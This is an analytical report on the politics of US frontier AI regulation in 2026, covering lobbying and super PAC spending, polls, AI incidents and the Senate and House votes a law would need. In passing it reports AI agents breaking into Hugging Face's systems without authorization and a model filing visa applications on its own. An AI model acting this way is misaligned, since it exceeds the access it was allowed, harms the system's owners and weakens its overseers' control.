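OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by the watchdog group POGO. The exact sum is uncertain, because Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) added up the companies' own declarations and got $5.79 million, a gap it attributed to different accounting methods. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists employed by six AI and technology companies early in the year, more than one for every two members of Congress.

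Estimates of total AI lobbying spending are rougher. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. This figure can include a client's whole fee when AI was one of several subjects, and it excludes spending on companies' in-house lobbyists.

Some of this money comes from groups that want more rules. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants copyright protection against AI companies, spent more than $1 million on lobbyists in 2025. OpenAI's recent lobbying covered safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Anthropic's spending alone shows that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

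Political scientists have had trouble showing that the side with more money wins. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues drew a random sample of 98 issues from lobbyists' disclosure reports, interviewed more than 300 people involved, and followed each issue for up to four years from 1999. By the end, policy had not changed on about 60 percent of the issues, and the side that spent more on lobbying had won only about half the time. The researchers argued that this was because existing policy already reflects earlier victories by powerful groups, and because rich and poor groups are often on the same side.

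This finding is less reassuring for supporters of a frontier law than it sounds. No such federal law exists, so opponents win whenever Congress doesn't act. The study also predates super PACs, and its sample could not include issues that seemed too hopeless for anyone to lobby on.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found clearer evidence that money buys access. In an experiment published in 2016, a liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local members who had all donated to campaigns. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to make themselves available when they knew that donors were coming. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

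Access may matter most in committee, where few people are watching. In *Buying Time* (1990), Richard Hall and Frank Wayman studied three House bills from the early 1980s and found that sympathetic members who received more in contributions did more committee work, such as offering amendments and negotiating. The sample is small, but this kind of influence would not show up in a study of floor votes. Such influence would be more useful to an industry that wants a softer definition of "safety incident" than to one that wants to defeat a popular bill outright.

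AI companies and executives give to the leaders of both parties. Citation Needed's *Elections*, a tracker built on federal filings, lists $108,887 for Speaker Johnson and $104,300 for Hakeem Jeffries. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia received $112,750, then in his victory speech attacked technology executives who build bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction.

### What the AI super PACs bought

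A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two rival networks of super PACs dominated AI-related election spending in 2026. Leading the Future wants light federal rules that override stricter state ones, while Public First, which Brad Carson co-founded, wants stronger regulation.

| Network | Main backers | Total reported after the election | Independent spending in federal filings | Candidates for Congress who won |
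|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman | At least $54 million | $37.3 million | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | More than $63 million | $26.4 million | 10 of 17 |

The totals and win records come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First supplied its own total. The lower figure for Leading the Future comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The lower figure for Public First is the sum of $18.5 million from its Democratic arm (Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026) and $7.9 million from its Republican arm (Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*, 2026). The gaps probably come from state races and issue advertising, which groups do not always have to report as election spending. Each network also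 has a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Public First's nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic says the nonprofit may not use its money on elections.

Leading the Future's win rate of about 85 percent is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The same practice inflated the record of the crypto industry's main super PAC, on which Leading the Future is modeled. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the crypto group won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

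Both AI networks spent most heavily in the primaries, where voters cannot choose by party. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, put their primary spending at $50.7 million. By late October, only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Favoring primaries was sensible, given the evidence on persuasion. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising persuade almost nobody in a general election, but some of the experiments in primaries did find effects.

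The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and ran for a Manhattan House seat. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him and Public First spent $13.2 million for him, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Bores lost the June primary even though the network supporting him spent more. A single race cannot show what would have happened without either network's money, so his loss does not prove that Leading the Future's spending worked.

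Leading the Future may have lost more from this than it gained. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Greg Brockman, the company's president, withdrew a planned $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. In June, two Democratic operatives formed another super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, to oppose the network, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported.

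Leading the Future's largest bet in the general election was on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. It spent $5.2 million on her, including her primary, and she lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, supported losing Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas.

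Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". A national swing to the Democrats explains them at least as well, because Republicans whom his own network supported also lost. In Florida's 25th District, Public First spent $857,400 on the Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had helped in his primary. The candidates' parties were a better predictor of these races than the AI networks that backed them.

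The money also didn't reliably buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million in support, wants "federal guardrails". Public First spent almost $1 million on Representative Celeste Maloy, who is now a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. But she had already introduced a bill on testing AI for nuclear risks, so Public First probably chose her because of her views.

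Campaign spending could still deter members from acting. A member who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor anything, and that decision would not appear in any roll call. The usual example is the crypto industry, which spent heavily to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Eight months later, Congress passed the industry's favored law on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar, with many Democratic votes. But in 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate and he won, so the threat now looks weaker. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to fear voters on AI much more than they fear pro-AI spending.

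Stopping a bill also costs less than passing one. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, responded to the election by pointing out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. His side therefore needs only 41 senators to block a bill, and the network's losses in House races do not change that.

### What voters want and what they vote on

Polls show wide support for regulating AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from early 2026, which Hendrix cites, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 77 percent among Democrats and 53 percent among Republicans. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent of US adults favored keeping "rules for AI safety and data security" even if that slowed development. The Gallup question is useful because it mentions a trade-off,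 but it combines safety with data security, so someone worried only about stolen passwords could agree.

None of these questions offers a choice between the bills in Congress. A person who thinks the government has done too little might want a federal ceiling, a federal minimum or a ban on superintelligence. Most voters have probably never formed an opinion on whether states should be allowed to go further than federal law, the issue that has divided the FRONTIER Act's sponsors.

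People can also support a policy without changing their vote over it, and a poll that measures only support doesn't show how many would. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a House district and 65 percent of them, or 195,000, want more regulation of AI. Their representative opposes it and would otherwise win by 20,000 votes. Each person who switches to the opponent over AI cuts that margin by two votes, so the representative still wins by 12,200 if 2 percent of the 195,000 switch, but loses by 3,400 if 6 percent do.

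Gun control is the standard example of a bill failing despite a shocking incident and broad public support. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, about 90 percent of Americans supported background checks for more gun sales. In April 2013 the Senate voted 54 to 46 for such a bill, six votes short of the 60 needed to end debate. Opponents were fewer but more likely to choose candidates based on the issue, and many lived in states whose senators needed their votes.

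Public opinion counts for more when people care about a subject. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 state policies with opinion in each state in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012). Policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, but more often on prominent issues. Most state governments have no filibuster, so the match in Congress could easily be worse.

AI was a prominent issue by November. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it. Fifty-six percent called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) lists Democrats who won after campaigning against data centers or large technology companies, including Brown in Ohio and Manny Rutinel in Colorado.

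The exit poll is weaker evidence of voter pressure for a frontier safety law than it appears. Voters can call several issues major factors, and many who gave this answer would have voted for the same party anyway. The question also combined AI with data centers, which raise immediate worries about electricity bills and land. A representative could respond to those voters by making data centers pay more for power, without regulating the release of dangerous models. The 73 senators who advanced the November bill on energy permits and data-center costs may have been responding in roughly this way.

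### What changed after Mythos

The response to Anthropic's Mythos announcement in April 2026 is better evidence that people changed their minds, because some of them said so. Bullock describes a "remarkable shift" in the White House. After months of dismissing national-security risks from AI, senior officials began to talk about balancing innovation and safety, and even considered requiring developers to get approval before release, as drug companies must. Within about two months, the administration had issued its June testing order and used export controls against Anthropic's models.

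In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan changed her view most clearly. She told Hendrix that Mythos had shown "in an instant" that AI carries enormous risk. Obernolte was already looking for a Democratic partner, so Mythos seems to have done more to bring Trahan to their bill than to inspire it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not publicly change his view, although other cabinet members did.

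Infobae reports that OpenAI called its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking a system without authorization. In September, state lawmakers called for a slowdown and House Democrats requested a vote on AI safeguards. In October, the Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas about security incidents and privacy. The visa applications by Anthropic's model led to the administration's directive on reporting incidents.

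All of these were letters, investigations or executive actions. The House proposals came mostly after the election. Between November 10 and 19, members introduced the American AI Security Act, outlined the SAFE AI Act and published the revised terms of the FRONTIER Act. More than two dozen members also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that month. Its co-chairs are two Democrats and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. According to Lau and colleagues, the caucus will act as a rapid-response group, using members' contacts in industry and intelligence to find out what caused an AI failure and advise Congress.

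The timing makes it hard to separate the effect of incidents from that of the election. Staff need months to draft a bill, so one begun after the July break-in could well have come out in November. But members also had reason to publish quickly once voters had shown concern. Mike Lawler of New York, the Republican who co-sponsored the American AI Security Act, had lost his seat a week earlier, so fear of the next election cannot explain his support.

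### When a shock produces a law

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives the best-known account of how crises lead to laws. A crisis draws attention to a problem, but Congress usually acts only if someone already has a workable proposal and the political conditions are right. Otherwise, attention fades and the chance passes. Lists of laws that followed disasters can make the theory look stronger than it is, because people tend to forget the disasters that no law followed.

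| Shock | What Congress did | Time to a law |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous medicine kills more than 100 people, 1937 | Required proof of safety before the sale of new drugs | About 8 months |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | Passed the Oil Pollution Act | 17 months |
| Sandy Hook shooting, 2012 | Senate bill fell short of 60 votes | Narrower law in 2022, after another school shooting |
| Equifax data breach, 2017 | Made credit freezes free; no general data-security law | 8 months for the freezes |
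| Second Boeing 737 MAX crash, 2019 | Tightened aircraft certification, in a spending package | 21 months |
| Colonial Pipeline cyberattack, 2021 | Required critical infrastructure companies to report incidents, in a spending package | 10 months |
| East Palestine train derailment, 2023 | A Senate committee approved a rail safety bill | None by January 2025 |

The number of deaths does not explain the pattern. The pipeline attack led to a law although nobody died, while the Sandy Hook killings did not lead to one for almost ten years. In several of the successful cases, Congress already had a proposal. For example, members had been working on a new food and drug law since 1933. Twice, the final text was part of a spending package that Congress had to pass anyway.

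The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is the closest parallel to the frontier debate. For more than a decade, bills on oil-spill liability had failed largely because the House wanted federal law to override state liability rules and leading senators did not. After the ship ran aground in Alaska, the House gave way, and the 1990 law left states free to impose stricter liability. A shock can therefore settle a dispute over state law. But it took a disaster that people could see on television every night, and the spill had made the position of the main opponents, shipping and oil interests, very hard to defend.

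By that standard, the AI incidents of 2026 are fairly mild. They exposed weak controls but killed nobody, and most people never saw any damage. Congress also had no agreed text when they happened. By contrast, several chip export bills already existed when the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive raised fears of Chinese espionage, so House leaders could quickly support adding existing text to the defense bill. Mythos had been public for three months when Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, and by then opponents were already objecting to its terms on state law.

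### What evidence from 2027 could separate them

If Congress passes a law in 2027, all three explanations will look right, because the election that gave Democrats their new majorities also replaced members, went badly for the industry's candidates and followed a year of incidents. The most useful comparisons will therefore be between members who served both before and after the election, especially those from the same party and similar districts.

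If money matters most, members who received large sums from Leading the Future should oppose binding rules, or support a federal ceiling, more often than similar members who did not. Researchers would have to check each member's position before the money arrived, or they would mistake cases like Maloy's for influence. They should also look at committee amendments, because floor votes might not reflect what lobbyists achieved. Lobbying reports for the first quarter of 2027, due in April, will list the bills each company worked on. Companies do not have to disclose in these reports which side they took, so researchers would need to compare the reports with letters, testimony and changes in the bills' text.

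Public opinion should have its strongest effect on members who could lose their seats over AI. If Republicans who narrowly won re-election in November support a frontier bill and those in safe seats do not, pressure from voters is the more likely cause. Pollsters could help by asking about data centers and frontier models separately, and by asking whether people would vote against a representative they otherwise like over the issue. If a large majority supports regulation but very few would switch their vote over it, that would explain why members feel free to ignore the polls.

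Congress records when each member cosponsors a bill, so researchers can check whether support rises after an incident. If cosponsors from both parties, in safe and competitive districts alike, jumped in the weeks after a new break-in, the change would be hard to attribute to money or to the last election. If an incident in the spring leads only to hearings and another executive order, as the 2026 incidents mostly did, the shock theory will be plausible only for a much worse incident or a bill that both parties have already agreed on.

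## Which combinations of votes could pass a law?

Money, voters and incidents help a bill only if they win over members whose votes it still lacks. Political scientists call the member whose consent decides the outcome a pivotal voter. If all 100 senators lined up from the most to the least willing to support a particular bill, the pivotal one would be the 60th, because ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. If that senator accepts the bill, the 40 after them cannot stop it.

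Democrats will have 56 senators in January, counting the independents who sit with them. If all 56 favor a bill more than any Republican does, getting the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster depends on the fourth most willing Republican. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would then need 11 Republicans, a quarter of that party's senators.

The House is easier for Democrats. With the 260 seats that CNA reported, they could lose 42 Democratic votes and still reach 218 without any Republicans. But overriding a veto takes 290 votes, so it would need 30 Republicans even if every Democrat voted for the bill. The table assumes that everyone votes and that Republicans win both Louisiana runoffs.

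| Situation | Votes needed in the Senate | Votes needed in the House |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats support the bill and Trump accepts it | 56 Democrats and 4 Republicans | 218 of the 260 Democrats |
| Democrats support the bill and Trump vetoes it | 56 Democrats and 11 Republicans | 260 Democrats and 30 Republicans |
| Republicans support the bill and Trump accepts it | 44 Republicans and 16 Democrats | 175 Republicans and 43 Democrats |

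Sponsors have to replace every supporter who drops out. If six Democratic senators rejected a bill because it displaced state laws, its sponsors would need ten Republicans instead of four to end debate.

Republicans could conceivably find 43 House Democrats to support a bill that preempts state laws, but Jeffries, as Speaker, would probably never bring it to a vote. He will also have other priorities. The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) describes a 100-day agenda focused on living costs and oversight of the administration.

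Trump's consent is worth the votes of seven Republican senators and 30 Republican representatives. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. In his March framework, he told Congress not to create a "new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI", according to the text in OrangeSlices AI's *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A dedicated review agency like Rasser's would clearly go against that instruction. An office inside the Commerce Department might not, though Trump could still object to its powers.

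Democrats cannot easily avoid the 60-vote threshold through the budget process, which Republicans tried to use for their moratorium in 2025. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, and keeping it then takes 60 votes. Money for CAISI might survive an objection, but a duty to publish safety plans almost certainly would not.

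### Republicans who have shown interest

Eight of the 29 members of the new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus are Republicans, according to the list in *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026). Three of the eight represent Utah. Two more Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, cosponsored the FRONTIER Act. Another, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, signed a September letter asking House leaders to take up AI safeguards immediately, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. That makes 11 Republicans, some of whom may not be back in January, and overriding a veto would take almost three times as many.

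Joining the caucus is also a small commitment. Besides responding to incidents, its members plan to draft proposals, endorse existing bipartisan bills and involve colleagues outside the relevant committees. But a caucus cannot amend a bill or send one to the floor. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes the Republican membership as notable because the White House firmly opposes regulation.

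The caucus may be most useful as a place to agree on a single bill. Its members include sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, the American AI Security Act and the ban on superintelligence. The launch announcement endorsed none of these bills. If the sponsors agreed on one, an undecided Republican would at least know which bill to consider.

Four Republican senators should be easier to find than 30 representatives, but they might not all support the same bill. Ted Cruz and John Thune spent part of this year negotiating a duty of care for frontier developers. Josh Hawley co-wrote the bill for mandatory testing and is leading an investigation into OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. But Cruz wants federal law to override state rules, while Hawley spoke out against the 2025 moratorium, so a clause on state law that satisfies one of them could lose the other's vote.

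Some Republicans may fear defying the White House more than they dislike regulation, but a little evidence suggests they could survive defying it. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator whose AI bill the administration opposed, beat a sitting Republican state senator in a June primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, according to Broadband Breakfast. That was one local race, though, and Trump might campaign much harder against a member of Congress who voted to override his veto.

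### What the outside groups want

Interest groups can affect the vote count because their support gives members political cover and their opposition makes a vote riskier. Twenty organizations, including AI safety groups and the child-safety group Common Sense Media, backed the September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation. They wanted a federal minimum standard and opposed any deal that would "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

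Some safety groups are more flexible. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the July version of the FRONTIER Act "the strongest federal proposal to date", but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. ARI also objected that developers would still decide for themselves whether a risky model's benefits justified releasing it. Others want far more, including Irreplaceable, which began a seven-figure campaign this week to halt all frontier development, according to the Associated Press.

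Child-safety advocates worry that Congress will trade away state protections for rules on catastrophic risk. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft would give up child-safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill addressed part of this complaint by protecting state laws on minors.

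The sponsors of the June draft also offered labor unions a research hub on AI's effects on workers and better data from layoff notices, according to Roll Call. The AFL-CIO still criticized the draft's preemption. In its own AI program, it mainly seeks bargaining rights and protections at work, which a frontier safety bill would barely affect.

State officials differ on how much to leave to Washington. Keith reported that Fiefia said at the December 1 conference that states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Fiefia would probably prefer a federal minimum to the July bill, which seems close to his division of subjects but would bar the core of his own Utah proposal.

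The largest developers now ask for more regulation than many members of Congress do. On November 30, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to halt development of any model too powerful to contain easily. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. These demands go well beyond the draft bill Anthropic gave Congress.

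Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Yet Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". A member of Congress could reasonably ask whether OpenAI's lobbyists will support such limits or oppose them once there is a bill to vote on.

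Frontier bills mostly exempt the smaller firms whose compliance costs worry Matt Schruers. Those firms therefore have more to gain from high thresholds and protection for open models than from fighting over audits that would not apply to them.

Some business leaders support a blocking power. The Leadership Now Project's roadmap, which Lau and colleagues describe, calls for mandatory incident reports, authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, and rules on AI liability. Developers might find liability the hardest of the three to accept, because one successful lawsuit over a disaster could cost them far more than years of audits.

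National-security Republicans are mainly concerned about China. Representative Sam Liccardo said competition with China is the argument he hears against safety rules, according to Saxena. These Republicans would probably reject anything that seemed to slow American developers but might support requirements to protect model weights from theft. Mike Lawler, who leaves Congress in January, went further and cosponsored legislation that would require NSA reviews.

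In the table, "open" means that members of the group have shown some interest without a settled position.

| Group | Voluntary commitments | One national standard | Federal minimum | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups | Not enough | Most oppose; a few accept it with conditions | Support | Most support |
| Child-safety advocates | Not enough | Oppose | Support | Open |
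| Labor | Little stated | Oppose | Open | Little stated |
| State officials | Many want binding rules | Many oppose | Many support | Little stated |
| National-security Republicans | Many support | Open | Open | Split |
| Populist Republicans | Hawley wants mandatory tests | Split | Open | Open |
| Large developers | Six signed the Accord | Their trade groups support | Split | Anthropic supports; others less clear |
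| Smaller firms | Generally prefer | Generally support | Worry about cost | Worry about delay |

### Where the demands overlap and collide

Liccardo thinks disclosure, transparency and outside audits could move quickly because large developers and safety advocates both support them. Incident reporting may have even wider support. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the White House task force has put Emil Michael, the Pentagon official involved in the Anthropic dispute, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches. Congress could make that process mandatory without asking the administration to accept a new idea.

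There is much less agreement on audits. The White House Accord lets each company hire its own auditor, Trahan's revision would have the government assign one, and Amodei wants evaluators inside the company. Many members who support "independent audits" might therefore vote against a particular bill once they saw who chose the auditor and what happened after a bad result.

State law is the hardest problem because a concession to one side can lose more votes than it gains. Suppose all 56 Democratic senators and two Republicans support a federal minimum, 58 in total. If the sponsors replace it with a ceiling, gaining ten Republicans but losing 15 Democrats, they have 53 votes and are further from 60. The real numbers are unknown, but the hostile response to the June draft suggests that a ceiling would lose many Democrats.

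A compromise could limit preemption to catastrophic risk, delay it until the federal rules were working, and end it after a few years. That would meet several objections to the July bill, but not the demand in the September letter. Safety groups also have less reason to settle for it after the election.

Sponsors could instead leave state law out of the text. Stricter state rules would normally survive as long as a company could obey both the state and federal rules, so the federal law would in practice be close to a minimum standard. Industry lobbyists would certainly notice this, but a Republican senator might find it easier to support than a clause that expressly protects California's laws.

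### Chip exports and the defense bill

Congress is now close to passing limits on AI chip exports by adding them to the annual defense authorization bill. This helps their chances because Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for the last half century, and few members want to explain a vote against military pay. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved by mid-October. Negotiators from the two chambers work out the final text and can add measures that neither version contained.

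They are adding three bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips after export. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, first by negotiating with allies and then by applying American rules to foreign suppliers.

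The House-passed defense bill had no comparable chip limits, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, cites people familiar with the talks as saying that House and Senate leaders had approved the additions but still needed the consent of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Scott gave it on December 3, shortly before his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. For a few days, the additions had depended on Scott's consent, regardless of whether 60 senators supported them.

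As of December 5, the limits were not yet law. The negotiators expected to release the full text within days. Both chambers would then have to pass the bill, and Trump would have to sign it. He has repeatedly said China should not get Blackwell chips, so he seems unlikely to veto the bill over that provision.

The same route failed a year ago, when Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to use the 2025 defense bill to give American buyers first claim on advanced chips. Nvidia and the White House successfully lobbied to remove the provision. This year the Huang scandal made it much harder to argue Nvidia's side. Anthropic and OpenAI also supported all three bills, so members could restrict one large AI company with the approval of two others.

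Tiahrt (2026), by contrast, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should leave the chip limits out because they would harm the American industry. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, but it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region in the three months to October. The softening of the MATCH Act also shows that a must-pass bill does not end lobbying. An earlier version would have prohibited companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but they will now be able to ask permission to do so.

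A frontier safety bill would have a harder time on this route. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, but no committee has voted on the FRONTIER Act. Chip exports are also a federal matter, so the negotiators never had to decide what would happen to state laws. House leaders tried and failed to add preemption of state AI laws to last year's defense bill.

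If sponsors got a safety law into a defense bill, Trump would find it harder to veto. In December 2020 he vetoed the defense bill, partly because it did not repeal legal protections for social media companies. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term. Many Republicans who voted to override would probably not have defied him over a separate technology bill. The next defense bill would normally reach a final vote around December 2027, so sponsors who want a law sooner would have to use a spending bill.

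### A narrow bill or a broad package

A narrow bill could require frontier developers to report serious incidents and hire outside auditors, and leave everything else for later. It would go through fewer committees and give opponents less to attack. Trump might sign an incident-reporting law, since his task force wants the reports. The main risk is that Congress would then consider the job done. Members who voted for a modest law in the spring could tell worried voters in the fall that they had already dealt with AI. Supporters of a blocking power would also have lost the most popular part of their bill.

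A broad package lets sponsors offer something to each group whose votes they need. DLA Piper noted that the June draft combined provisions from several bipartisan bills, including measures on fraud, cybersecurity, whistleblowers and data-center efficiency. The draft also included a study of federal agencies' dealings with AI platforms over speech, which might appeal to conservatives worried about censorship. NetChoice objected to the audits but supported the education and workforce measures. However, the additions did not win over the AFL-CIO or the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission, who cared more about state law.

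Congress can pass a large package, as it recently did with the energy permitting bill, which runs to nearly 500 pages and amends several major environmental laws. The Senate approved it 62 to 33 on November 19, and the House followed on December 1 by 249 to 176, with 46 Democrats in favor, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). Representative Greg Casar had urged Democrats to hold out for better terms, since their party would soon control both chambers. Eleven Republicans opposed the bill, including Chip Roy of Texas, who objected to the government taking private land for power lines.

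But Trump wanted that bill and has said he will sign it. An AI package would need provisions that he wanted enough to accept safety rules in return. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which includes measures on children's safety, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and AI education. Democrats could agree to several of these without giving up a federal minimum, but the framework would also set a national standard in place of state laws, which most of them refuse to accept.

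A narrow bill therefore looks more likely to pass in 2027, especially if it leaves stricter state laws alone and sponsors can attach it to a spending bill. A power to block releases would probably have to pass as part of a package, because few Republicans have asked for that power and Trump would expect something in exchange. Sponsors could also start with the narrow bill and try for the stronger one later. If the narrow law required developers to report near misses as well as actual harm, the reports might give the fourth and eleventh Republican senators a reason to support the stronger bill.
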